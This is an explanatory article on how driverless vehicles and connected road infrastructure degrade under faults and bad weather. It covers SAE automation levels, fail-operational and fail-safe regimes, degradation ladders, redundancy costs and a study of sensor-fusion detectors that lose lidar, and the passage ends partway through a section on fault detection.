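# How driverless vehicles and connected roads degrade under stress, and how their failure modes are assessed

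## How driverless vehicles and connected roads work, and what can go wrong

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle in which computers steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and nobody on board has to be ready to take the wheel. Robotaxis have carried paying passengers this way since 2020, in a limited number of cities. Some vehicles also exchange data with traffic signals that broadcast their timing, roadside radios, other vehicles, and remote computers and people. Both the vehicle and the network can lose some of their abilities during a trip, for example when a camera fails, fog comes down, or a power cut darkens a row of signals. The driver of an ordinary car makes up for most such losses, but a driverless vehicle has no driver to do so. Designers aim for graceful degradation, which means that the system loses capability in controlled steps rather than all at once.

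### The driving loop

Most automated vehicles run through six steps many times a second: sensing, localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each step uses the output of the earlier ones. For example, a car might run through these steps when it is about to turn right across a cycle lane and a cyclist is coming up from behind.

A driverless car's sensors supply raw measurements of its surroundings and its own motion. Cameras record colour and shape but give distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, and produces a cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, in less detail, but also measures how fast an object is approaching. Satellite receivers, wheel-speed sensors and gyroscopes track the car's own motion. All these measurements need accurate time stamps. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth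 of a second, so an unnoticed delay of that length between a camera image and a lidar scan makes the same lamp post appear in two different places.

Localization uses the measurements to work out where the car is and which way it is facing, usually by matching landmarks against a stored map. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres among tall buildings, more than the width of a lane.

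Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. It relies on localization to establish that the strip on the right is a cycle lane, or that the red light overhead applies to this lane and not the next one. Prediction uses the cyclist's track over many frames to estimate whether she will ride straight on or slow down. Planning combines those estimates with the route and the traffic rules to produce a path with a speed at every point, for example one where the car waits for the cyclist and then turns. Control converts the path into steering angle and brake pressure. The sensors measure what the car did, and the loop begins again.

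Some developers train one large neural network to do several of these steps together. Later steps still depend on earlier ones, but engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect. In either design, an early mistake can affect the later steps. If perception misses the cyclist, for example, planning can work as designed and still turn the vehicle into her path.

### Who drives, and where

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers. Its definition of an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task has six parts:

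- steering;
- control of speed;
- watching the surroundings and preparing a response;
- carrying out the response;
- planning manoeuvres;
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals.

The driving task does not include choosing a destination. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

J3016 defines levels from 0 to 5 by how they divide roles between person and machine. At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives with help. The lay guide *Driving Automation Definitions* treats anyone who has to pay attention as still driving. A system counts as an ADS from Level 3 up. At Level 3, it performs the whole driving task under defined conditions, but a person must stay ready to take over when it issues a request or when the vehicle has plainly broken. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after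 the request. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar fails, and the system slows down and continues while the person gets ready to take over.

A Level 4 system also drives only under defined conditions, but it must handle its own failures. When it can no longer continue, it must bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, without human help. Under the new short descriptor for Level 4 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (revised September 2026), nobody has to take over the driving to keep the risk down within the defined conditions. Level 5 removes the restriction to defined conditions.

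Unlike Level 3, Level 4 requires that an automatic stop be available in every case that calls for one. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves onto an empty shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot manage a stop where the road has no shoulder. The level applies to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car may offer Level 4 parking and Level 2 motorway driving.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system, including roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One ODD in SAE International's list covers a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the UN's draft global technical regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed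 limits, weather, lighting, and the other traffic they expect.

The limits of an ODD are less sharply defined than in the military base example. Suppose a highway feature requires visible lane lines, and the lines disappear for a short stretch. According to SAE International, the system may continue by using its map or following the car ahead until the lines return. If they stay hidden for longer, it asks the person to take over. The ADS has only its own sensors to determine when conditions have changed too much, so a system that underestimates the rain may also be wrong about whether it is still inside its ODD.

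### The connected road

On a connected road, a vehicle gets information from roadside equipment as well as from its own sensors. The basic equipment is the roadside unit, a fixed radio, often with sensors and a computer, that exchanges data with passing vehicles. Engineers call this exchange vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I). The wider term, V2X, also covers messages to and from other vehicles and road users. A few standard message types carry most of the content.

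| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Signal phase and timing (SPaT) | Roadside unit at a traffic signal | What each group of lights shows now, and when it is due to change |
| Map (MAP) | Roadside unit | The layout of the lanes at a junction, and which group of lights governs which lane |
| Vehicle status (Basic Safety Message in the US, Cooperative Awareness Message in Europe) | Vehicle | Position, speed and heading, repeated at short intervals |
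| Hazard notice | Vehicle or roadside unit | An event such as roadworks or a slippery surface |

The first two belong together, because a vehicle can use the information that signal group 4 will stay green for another six seconds only if it can tell whether that group controls its lane.

Over short distances, radios can send messages directly to each other, using either a variant of Wi-Fi or a cellular mode that needs no mast. Over longer distances, messages go through the mobile network, so the link fails if the network does.

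The same network connects the vehicle to cloud services, which distribute map updates, assign trips and collect diagnostic data. It also connects the vehicle to a remote assistance centre, where people give advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The ADS performs the whole driving task throughout, which distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Remote assistance has become common enough that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance in August 2026 on how to train and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

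Vehicles vary widely in how much they rely on roadside equipment. A robotaxi may read the traffic light with its cameras and use a SPaT message only as a check. Automated valet parking can rely on such equipment far more heavily, since European Union approval rules allow the system to use the car park's own markers and sensors to perform the driving task. If those sensors fail, the vehicle loses some of the information it uses to drive, even though nothing on board has broken.

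### Faults, errors, failures and limits

Computer scientists who study dependability distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and their usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a cracked connector behind a camera, and it can lie dormant for months. An error is a wrong internal state. For example, a pothole breaks the connector's contact, and the camera's last image stays in memory while the software goes on processing it as if it were new. A failure occurs when the service that the system delivers departs from correct service, as when the car drives on towards a pedestrian who is missing from the old image.

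Laprie names the links of this chain in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation carries the error to the edge of the system, and the resulting failure can cause a fault in whatever depends on that system. Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The frozen picture is a failure of the camera but a fault in the ADS that contains the camera. A failure mode is a particular way of failing. A camera can fail by showing a frozen picture or a black one, and the frozen picture is more dangerous because a black one is easy to detect.

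Some time often passes between the error and the failure, so designers can add checks that act in between. A check that detects the unchanged image, for example, lets the vehicle slow down or switch to other sensors before anybody is in danger.

But not every dangerous event starts with something broken. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, allow for two routes to a service failure: either the system does not comply with its specification, or the specification did not describe the system's function adequately. The car industry has a separate safety standard for each side of a similar divide. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise while everything works as designed, because the design has a performance limit, and also with misuse that a developer could have foreseen. (The match is a loose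 one, since a component may meet a perfectly sensible specification and still be too weak for some situation on the road.)

A radar has malfunctioned if it stops reporting objects because its circuit has failed. A camera can reach a performance limit without any fault, such as when a car turns a corner into low evening sun and glare hides the traffic light in the image. There would be nothing to repair, and a new camera of the same model would do no better.

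The remedy depends on the type of failure. A spare radar protects against a broken circuit, but sun glare that blinds one camera will also blind a spare of the same type pointing the same way. To deal with glare, the developer needs a different kind of sensor, better software, or a narrower operational design domain (ODD).

Limits are also harder to detect during a trip. Fallback is what the ADS or a person does when the ADS can no longer drive normally. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, lists two triggers for it: the vehicle has gone outside its ODD, or a system failure has occurred. Neither trigger applies if a vehicle inside its ODD, with every part working, misclassifies an overturned trailer as open road. Unless another check detects a possible error, the vehicle does not degrade at all and continues at full speed.

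### Five kinds of stress

The UN's draft guidance on its ADS rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* summarises, separates nominal, critical and failure situations. That is a scale of how bad things have become. To understand the mechanisms it helps more to ask where the trouble starts, and on that basis there are five kinds of stress:

- Internal faults: a sensor, computer, brake or power supply on the vehicle stops working properly.
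- Bad weather and road conditions: rain, snow, glare, floodwater or worn lane markings reduce what the sensors can measure or what the tyres can grip.
- Loss of data or power outside the vehicle: a signal goes dark, a roadside unit falls silent or the mobile network drops out.
- Unusual behaviour by people: a police officer waves traffic through a red light, or a fire crew runs a hose across the street.
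- Disturbances that grow as they spread: a light touch of the brakes at the head of a line of cars becomes a full stop further back.

ISO 26262 mainly covers internal faults, while ISO 21448 covers most problems with weather and people. Both standards deal with individual vehicles, so they apply less well to the loss of outside services and to spreading disturbances. These problems also occur together. One storm can flood a street, cut power to its signals and bring out fire crews. *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (Land Line, 2026) reports that in early July the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, raised concerns with developers about vehicles that had impeded first responders.

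A degraded automated driving system (ADS) should not always stop, because the vehicle may be on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. Regulators have so far set the standard by comparison with human drivers. The new UN rules require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, due to take effect in July 2027, has a similar test (Global Times, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, 2026). The comparison gives less guidance after a lidar has failed, because human drivers don't use lidar.

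On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent its draft regulation on automated driving systems to the member countries of the relevant treaty. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. In meeting records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the UN drafts rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its use. Manufacturers will have to make that argument for combinations of stress that their vehicles may never have encountered.

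## What graceful degradation means

A system degrades gracefully if, after losing part of its capability, it moves to a lower level of service that its designers planned, stays safe during and after the move, and gives up no more service than the loss requires. A driverless car that loses a side radar and then avoids lane changes on that side meets this definition. A car that keeps driving as before does not, nor does one that brakes to a halt in the middle lane when it could have reached the next exit.

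People often confuse graceful degradation with redundancy, robustness and resilience. Redundancy means having more parts than normal operation needs, such as a second radar facing the same way. It can help a car degrade gracefully but doesn't guarantee it, since a badly designed car could have two radars and still shut down when either one fails. Robustness usually means that performance stays steady under a disturbance without the system changing mode, as when perception software works as well in drizzle as in sunshine. Resilience is broader and usually includes recovery, along with the engineers and dispatchers who get a stranded fleet moving again.

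Fault tolerance is the closest of the four to graceful degradation. ISO 26262 defines it as the ability to deliver a specified functionality in the presence of one or more specified faults, so whether a system qualifies depends on which functionality and faults the developer specified. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2017) describes the traditional aim as returning a program to states from which it meets its original specification. Sometimes the program cannot reach such a state, and the best it can do is meet a weaker specification. Fault-tolerant designs also assume a limit on how many parts fail at the same time. *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) points out that real failures sometimes break this assumption and can make a system completely unavailable, and it recommends graceful degradation as a complement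 to fault tolerance in such cases.

### Planning the weaker levels

Computer scientists worked on how to specify weaker levels of service long before driverless cars existed. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) proposed a relaxation lattice, an ordered family of specifications in which each member corresponds to a set of constraints, and stronger constraints give a more restrictive specification. A robotaxi, for example, might have to take the fastest route, keep up with traffic and avoid collisions. Its designers could allow it to drop the first requirement after a fault, and then the second, but it would always have to avoid collisions.

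The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten constraints that designers can relax independently already give 1,024 possible specifications. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, looked at embedded systems, meaning computers built into machines. They wanted a system to respond to individual failures by shedding non-critical features and preserving critical ones, rather than failing entirely. The accompanying paper, *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, groups components into subsystems to make the reasoning manageable. It also treats graceful degradation as measurable, by working out how useful the system remains under many combinations of failed components.

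### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Car engineers have three common words for what a system does after a fault, but they have not used them consistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature and found that some authors count reduced operation as fail-operational, while others reserve the word for full performance. A manufacturer's claim to have a fail-operational car could therefore mean either. Their own taxonomy uses four criteria, in this order:

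1. Is a fault present?
2. Is the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it poses no unreasonable risk?
3. Does it still provide its specified function?
4. Does its available performance reach the nominal level, which is what engineers expect of a fault-free system?

| Regime | Fault present? | Safe state? | Function provided? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
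| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Either | Not applicable |

In the paper's notation, f is a combination of faults and o(f) is the system's operability. o(f) equals 1 if the system is safe and provides its function, 0 if it is safe but no longer provides its function, and −1 if it is unsafe. When o(f) = 1, the system is fail-operational if its available performance p_a(f) is at least the nominal performance p_nom, and fail-degraded if it is lower.

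Each label describes how a vehicle responds to a particular combination of faults. The same car can be fail-operational when it loses one computer and fail-unsafe when it loses two. To label a whole vehicle, an engineer would have to know how it behaves under every combination, but the car industry often considers only one fault at a time.

Stolte and colleagues also distinguish a safe state from a minimal risk condition, because a vehicle may stop as planned and still pose an unreasonable risk where it stopped.

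Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy has limits. It assumes an adequate specification and a full account of the technology's limitations, so it leaves out cases such as low sun blinding a working camera. When they wrote, they had no evidence from series production, and they suspected that faults in real systems might not divide neatly into separate items.

### Losing half the brakes at 130 km/h

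Suppose a driverless car on a motorway has two brake channels. Together they slow it at 8 m/s², and each supplies half of that. The sensors reliably detect a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react. To stop in time, it needs

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where v is speed, t reaction time, a deceleration and d detection distance. At 130 km/h the car covers 18 metres while it reacts and 82 while it brakes, which just fits.

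If one channel then fails, the stopping distance from 130 km/h rises to about 181 metres, so a car that keeps its speed is fail-unsafe. If it slows to about 95 km/h, it can again stop within 100 metres and is fail-degraded. If it ends the trip and stops somewhere suitable, it is fail-safe. It would be fail-operational if either channel could supply the full 8 m/s² alone. Stolte and colleagues describe a similar case with two steering motors, and note that the failed motor can itself be fail-safe if it turns freely. The same is true of a brake channel that releases its wheels instead of locking them.

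At a gentle 2 m/s², the car needs about five seconds to slow from 130 to 95 km/h, and during that time it cannot stop within the distance it can see. Harder braking shortens this period but makes a collision from behind more likely. The taxonomy leaves the developer to judge whether the risk during those seconds is unreasonable.

### Why switching off is not enough

Many machines have an emergency button that cuts the power. The argument that a moving driverless car cannot rely on one goes like this:

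1. A machine is in a safe state only if it poses no unreasonable risk to anybody, including people outside it.
2. Cutting the power makes a bench saw safe because the motor is the source of the danger, and the blade soon stops.
3. A moving car is dangerous because of its speed and its position among other road users, and cutting the power does not immediately change either.
4. To lose speed without hitting anything, the car needs brakes, steering and some knowledge of its surroundings until it has stopped. From 130 km/h with half its brakes, that takes about nine seconds.
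5. In a Level 4 vehicle, nobody on board has to be ready to supply these functions.

Some part of the vehicle must therefore keep working after the fault. The car as a whole can be fail-safe only if some of its parts are fail-operational, or at least fail-degraded, until it has stopped.

A car needs steering and perception to stop safely. A train can stop without them because its brakes come on automatically when air pressure drops, rails steer it, and signals keep the next train at a distance. A car's brakes could also be designed to come on when the power fails, but the car would still need to steer and detect the traffic around it. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation by several of them in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a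 straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, they judged this fallback unsafe.

The objection is stronger at low speed. A delivery robot at walking pace stops within about a metre, so cutting its power may well be good enough in most places.

### Restricted operational domains

A car that can still drive after a fault must work out where it may do so. Colwell and colleagues proposed the restricted operational domain for this purpose. Brettin and colleagues summarise it as a subset of the ODD in which the vehicle can still function with its remaining subsystems. Their example is a sensor failure that shortens the detection range. The vehicle continues in a degraded mode and may finish its trip.

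Under the stopping formula, for example, if the detection range of the car above drops from 100 to 50 metres while its brakes are intact, its highest safe speed drops from 130 to about 88 km/h. Lorries drive at roughly that speed on many European motorways, so the developer might keep motorways in the restricted domain with a speed cap. If the developer excludes motorways, a car that is on one when the fault occurs is already outside its new domain and must leave the motorway or stop.

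Developers cannot derive the domain for two simultaneous faults just by overlapping the domains for each fault. A car may be able to drive on city streets by day after losing either its lidar or its front camera, but be unable to drive anywhere after losing both.

### The degradation ladder

Together, these ideas define a series of stages from full service to a standstill. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to that standstill.

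| Level | What the vehicle does | Trigger for the step down | Condition for going back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Drives anywhere in its ODD | None | None |
| Degraded mode | Drives in a restricted domain, perhaps more slowly | A loss that leaves enough capability to drive, such as one failed camera | The capability returns and a check confirms it |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Drives to a planned stop | A loss that leaves only enough capability to stop, or no way to stay inside the restricted domain | The cause clears before the stop, if the design allows the trip to resume |
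| Emergency stop | A simpler separate system stops the vehicle | The main driving software can no longer stop the vehicle safely | None until the vehicle is standing |
| Minimal risk condition | Stands still | The manoeuvre or emergency stop is complete | A person or a check confirms that the cause is gone, or a crew repairs the vehicle |

A vehicle can skip levels as it degrades. The emergency stop has to be prepared in advance, because the main software may fail without warning. Stolte and colleagues describe a system called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. During normal driving, the main software keeps supplying Safe Halt with an emergency path and a maximum speed along it. If the main software fails, Safe Halt follows that path and adjusts its speed using separate obstacle detection. The selector that switches between the two systems has to be fail-operational.

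Developers decide which fault leads to which level. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) sets out one possible policy for a modelled Level 4 vehicle. The vehicle continues in a degraded mode after a camera, lidar or radar failure, or after losing one computer, network path or power path. It stops after a steering or brake actuator fails, or when network delays become excessive. Under this policy, the car with half its brakes would stop instead of continuing at 95 km/h.

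A system should usually step down automatically and quickly, but it can wait before stepping back up. If a car in patchy fog returned to full speed as soon as its camera image passed the minimum quality, it might change mode every few seconds. A stricter threshold for stepping up than for stepping down prevents this, as does a waiting period.

### Handing responsibility to a person

Some ladders include levels where a remote operator shares the driving or takes it over. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* for a parcel van that drives itself between stops while a postman delivers on foot. In full autonomous driving, the ADS is responsible for control and safety. In limited autonomous driving, it still drives, but a remote operator watches continuously and shares responsibility for safety. The operator can also drive the van manually.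 The remaining mode is an emergency stop, after which the operator is in charge.

A monitoring program on the van, which the team calls a dependability cage, makes two checks throughout the trip. It uses speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that must stay clear and reports an obstacle if too many lidar points fall inside it. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops in poor light or when leaves cover the lens. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts the operator.

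If a rubbish bin narrows the road, the operator can switch the van to limited autonomous driving, which allows a smaller safety distance, and let it try again. This relaxes a constraint after a failure, much as in Herlihy and Wing's lattice, except that a person decides to relax it. Once past the bin, the van sends a request to return to full autonomy, and the operator has to confirm that the problem is over. The operator cannot remove leaves from a lens remotely, however, and must ask the postman to do it.

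The team wrote the switching logic in a form that suits model checking, in which a program searches every state the logic can reach for violations of a requirement. The guarantee depends on delays being negligible between the sensors and the rest of the ADS, and between the van and the control centre. A proof about the switching logic also cannot show that the sharpness threshold is right.

The tests used a one-eighth-scale model car and then a full-sized vehicle on a track in Brunswick, Germany. On the track, the team drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s. They had to filter out ghost points caused by noise in the lidar data and adjust the safe zone. The system then detected the object and requested an emergency stop. It did the same when they put a translucent bag over the camera lens. The paper gives the distance to the object as "1 m before impact", without specifying whether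 this was measured at the request or after the stop. From 5 m/s, a car needs about 1.6 metres to stop even under hard braking, so a request at one metre would have come too late.

Aniculaesei and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and give no rates for missed obstacles or false alarms. It is stronger evidence for the handover between van and operator than for graceful degradation. When an obstacle appeared, the van went straight from full service to an emergency stop, and it could use limited autonomous driving only as a step back toward full service. The team plans to let a future version request limited driving directly.

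A level that depends on a remote operator needs a level below it that works without one. Brettin and colleagues consider what happens if the connection drops while an operator is guiding a vehicle through roadworks outside its ODD. The operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the ADS may be unable to stop it safely in conditions it was not designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only if the vehicle has a dedicated system that can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

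### What redundancy costs

The more a vehicle must be able to do after a fault, the more spare equipment it needs. Duplicating everything is expensive, and each extra part needs wiring, testing and maintenance. Ferreira and Fallahi therefore propose to start from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and work out which capabilities each operating condition requires, which faults could remove them, and whether the vehicle should then keep driving or stop. They consider a design's cost only after it passes the safety checks, so no saving can make up for a missing capability.

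The method was tested on an invented vehicle with 18 main parts, eight of them sensors. Perception had to retain 70% of the reference performance in degraded driving and 50% when the vehicle only had to stop. The functions that manage the fallback had to retain 100% in both cases. The original design had enough capability overall but failed six checks on particular directions. The largest shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. Changing the policy so that camera, lidar and radar failures all led to a stop allowed the design to pass without new hardware.

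Removing parts alone achieved little, since the rear camera was the only one the vehicle could do without. The best design moved part of the rear lidar's function to the front lidar and removed the rear unit, which cut modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%. It remained cheaper than the original in all 5,000 variations of the cost assumptions.

Ferreira and Fallahi stress that their inputs are synthetic, so the percentage is not a forecast for a real car. Their cost model also leaves out towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles, even though the cheapest design relied on a policy of stopping the vehicle for four of the five kinds of sensor trouble. A robotaxi operator who had to pay for these might lose the whole saving. Even so, how much redundancy a vehicle needs depends on what it has to do after a fault.

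### Hard cases

Suppose a car develops a fault in a narrow street and pulls over without hitting anyone, but an ambulance then cannot get past. One US government framework, quoted by Stolte and colleagues, describes a safe state as one where "the vehicle and occupants are safe", and this stop would qualify. Their own definition is not limited to the vehicle and its occupants, and they add that engineers can judge a safe state only by considering neighbouring systems, including other road users. Since risk combines probability with severity, whether the stop was safe depends on how likely such a blockage was and how much harm it could do, not on whether an ambulance happened to come that day. If the car could have driven another fifty metres to a wider spot, it also gave up more service than the fault required.

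A car may keep driving with a fault it has not detected, such as a dead brake channel. If the other channel provides full nominal braking, the car meets the criteria for fail-operational, even though it has lost its reserve and the next brake fault could be disastrous. If the other channel is weaker and the car stays at 130 km/h, it is fail-unsafe, whether or not anything gets in its way. The car has not degraded gracefully in either case, because it made no planned move to a weaker level. Graceful degradation therefore depends on detecting the fault, which is hard when a sensor fails without reporting an error.

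The last case is a fleet in which every car behaves as designed but traffic across the city still jams. A shared cause, such as a mobile network failure, leads hundreds of cars to stop within minutes. On a street with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane free, but a second car beside it closes that side of the street. Each car may have qualified as fail-safe on the assumption that the traffic around it would keep moving, which is false once the other cars stop. The road network then fails to degrade in controlled steps even though each car does, so a rule such as "stop when in doubt" can be wrong for a large fleet even if it is reasonable for a single car.

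## Losing sensor information, and noticing the loss

Some sensors stop sending data when they fail. Failures are harder to detect in sensors that keep sending data in the usual format and at the usual rate while the data gets worse.

### How each sensor degrades

Cameras depend on contrast, which fog reduces because its droplets scatter light. Contrast falls with distance d roughly as e^(−βd), where β is larger for denser fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains, so β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22% of her contrast. Raindrops on the lens blur the image, snow covers lane markings, and low sun can saturate the part of the image that contains a traffic light. A splash of mud hides the same patch in every frame, and a damaged image sensor may lose only a few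 rows of pixels.

Lidar light must cross the fog twice, so the sensor receives only about 5% as much light from the pedestrian at 50 metres as it would in clear air. Raindrops and snowflakes near the car also reflect some pulses, which creates points where there is no object. A wet road reflects much of the light forward, away from the sensor, so patches of road disappear from the point cloud. Dirt on the cover blocks the lidar's view in one direction. A partial hardware fault can remove some of the beams, and the remaining ones may then miss a small object.

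Car radar typically uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. Heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat, and a layer of wet snow or mud on the bumper can block most of it. Misalignment is harder to spot. If a knock while parking turns the radar by one degree, a car 100 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to one side, possibly in the next lane.

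Tall buildings, tunnels, jamming and damaged antennas disturb satellite positioning, but rain and fog hardly affect it. Snow causes trouble indirectly by burying the landmarks that the car would match against its map, which makes the car more dependent on the satellites.

Since these weaknesses differ, developers combine data from the sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. Suppose a car's lidar measures distance much better than its cameras in clear weather, so the software gives the lidar's figure a weight of 90% and the cameras' figure 10%. Then a fault makes the lidar place a stopped van at 80 metres when it is really at 40, while the cameras estimate 42. The combined figure is 76 metres. The cameras' estimate is nearly right but barely affects the result, and it can help only if the software gives the faulty lidar less weight.

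### A detector that can lose its lidar

Neural networks learn such weights from data and can learn to rely too much on one sensor. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three published networks that combine camera images and lidar points in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the surroundings seen from above. They used altered copies of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. When they removed all the lidar data, the three networks scored zero, even though six cameras were still working. One reason they give is that lidar is so informative that networks come to depend on it during training and never learn to work without it.

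Their remedy, Grace-BEV, adds a path from the cameras to the map that does not need lidar. It has three steps:

1. The network builds two maps from the camera images. Map A uses lidar to place what the cameras show at the right distance, and map B uses the images alone.
2. A small router takes the average and maximum values of the lidar features and computes from them a number α between 0 and 1. The network blends the two maps as α·A + (1 − α)·B.
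3. A fusion block joins the blended map to the lidar's own features, multiplies every element by a learned weight between 0 and 1, and passes the result to the part of the network that marks objects.

The team trained the camera-only path first, then the router and fusion block, and finally the whole network. In the last two stages, a quarter of the training samples had no lidar data and another quarter had no images. When the team left out the samples without lidar, the score after a lidar failure dropped from 32.8 to 5.2.

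The scores are mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. A network that reports more doubtful objects finds more of the real ones but also makes more false detections. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class of object, such as pedestrians, and mAP averages it over all classes. These are the results for BEVFusion-MIT, one of the three networks:

| Simulated failure | Original network | With Grace-BEV |
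|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Lidar field of view narrowed | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| Faulty lidar reflections from objects | 34.3 | 59.9 |
| All lidar data lost | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| All camera images lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |

With the other two networks, Grace-BEV reached 34.2 and 34.7 after a complete lidar loss. It adds only 1.2 million parameters, and 0.05 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre chip. It also kept its lead when the team misaligned the camera and lidar by up to five degrees and half a metre, or delayed one of them by up to three frames. At 50 metres, a five-degree error shifts an object's apparent position sideways by more than 4 metres.

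The gain after a lidar failure brings Grace-BEV hardly above the 32.6 scored by a camera-only detector from the first stage of training. Other designs do better on this test. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, MoME, which another group published in 2025, scored 40.6 without lidar, though it has about twice as many parameters as BEVFusion-MIT and scored slightly lower than Grace-BEV when both ran without cameras.

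The router's average α fell from 0.81 with intact data to about 0.49 with no lidar, so the blend moved towards the camera-only map but still gave the lidar-guided one almost half the weight. An empty point cloud should give the router nearly the same input in every frame, so α should stay close to 0.49. Yet when the team fixed α at 0.5 in the same trained network, the score after a lidar failure was 24.1 instead of 32.8. These results are hard to reconcile, so the average weight is a poor guide to why the design works.

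None of these figures measures safe driving. A parked car off to the side counts as much towards mAP as one that blocks the lane ahead. The metric scores each frame separately, so it does not show whether a network misses a cyclist for a tenth of a second or for three seconds in a row. At the loosest of its four distance thresholds, nuScenes counts a detection as correct even if it is almost 4 metres from the object's true position, more than the width of a lane. No vehicle acted on the detections, so nobody can convert a fall from 68 to 33 into a number of crashes or a safe speed. Zhang and colleagues also warn that α is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, so a car with Grace-BEV would still need another signal to trigger slowing down.

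### Simulated bad weather

Zhang and colleagues also simulated fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness at five levels of severity. All except darkness alter the lidar data. The simulated fog dims the images and removes lidar points, more of them at longer range. Rain removes points at random and shifts others, and snow adds false ones.

Grace-BEV improved all three networks in every condition, by 1 to 7 points. In the heaviest rain it raised BEVFusion-MIT from 37.4 to 44.0, and in the densest fog from 50.0 to 55.4. In the heaviest snow the score rose only from 0.5 to 2.5, because both sensors were producing bad data and no choice of weights could make up for that.

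The same test includes CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar. In clear conditions it scored 56.3, well behind the networks that also used cameras. But in the heaviest rain it scored 36.7, beating four of the seven unmodified fusion networks. In the second-heaviest snow it scored 11.9, while all seven scored between 6.4 and 7.6. The networks differ in more than their sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cameras, but it is consistent with the concern that bad camera data can worsen a fused result. With Grace-BEV, the fusion networks scored just above CenterPoint in that snow.

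All this weather was artificial. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real rain, dirt and light interact over space and time, and they plan to test on recordings made in real bad weather.

### How a vehicle detects its own degradation

A planner that switches to a fallback after a fault must wait until the vehicle has observed or reliably inferred the fault, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. Developers have several ways to detect faults, and each misses some kinds.

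Hardware self-tests are the simplest way to notice lost sensor information. A lidar can report its temperature, its voltage and whether its motor turns at the right speed. The computer that receives camera images can check that each image has a new time stamp and differs from the last, which would catch a frozen picture. These tests do not catch performance limits such as glare.

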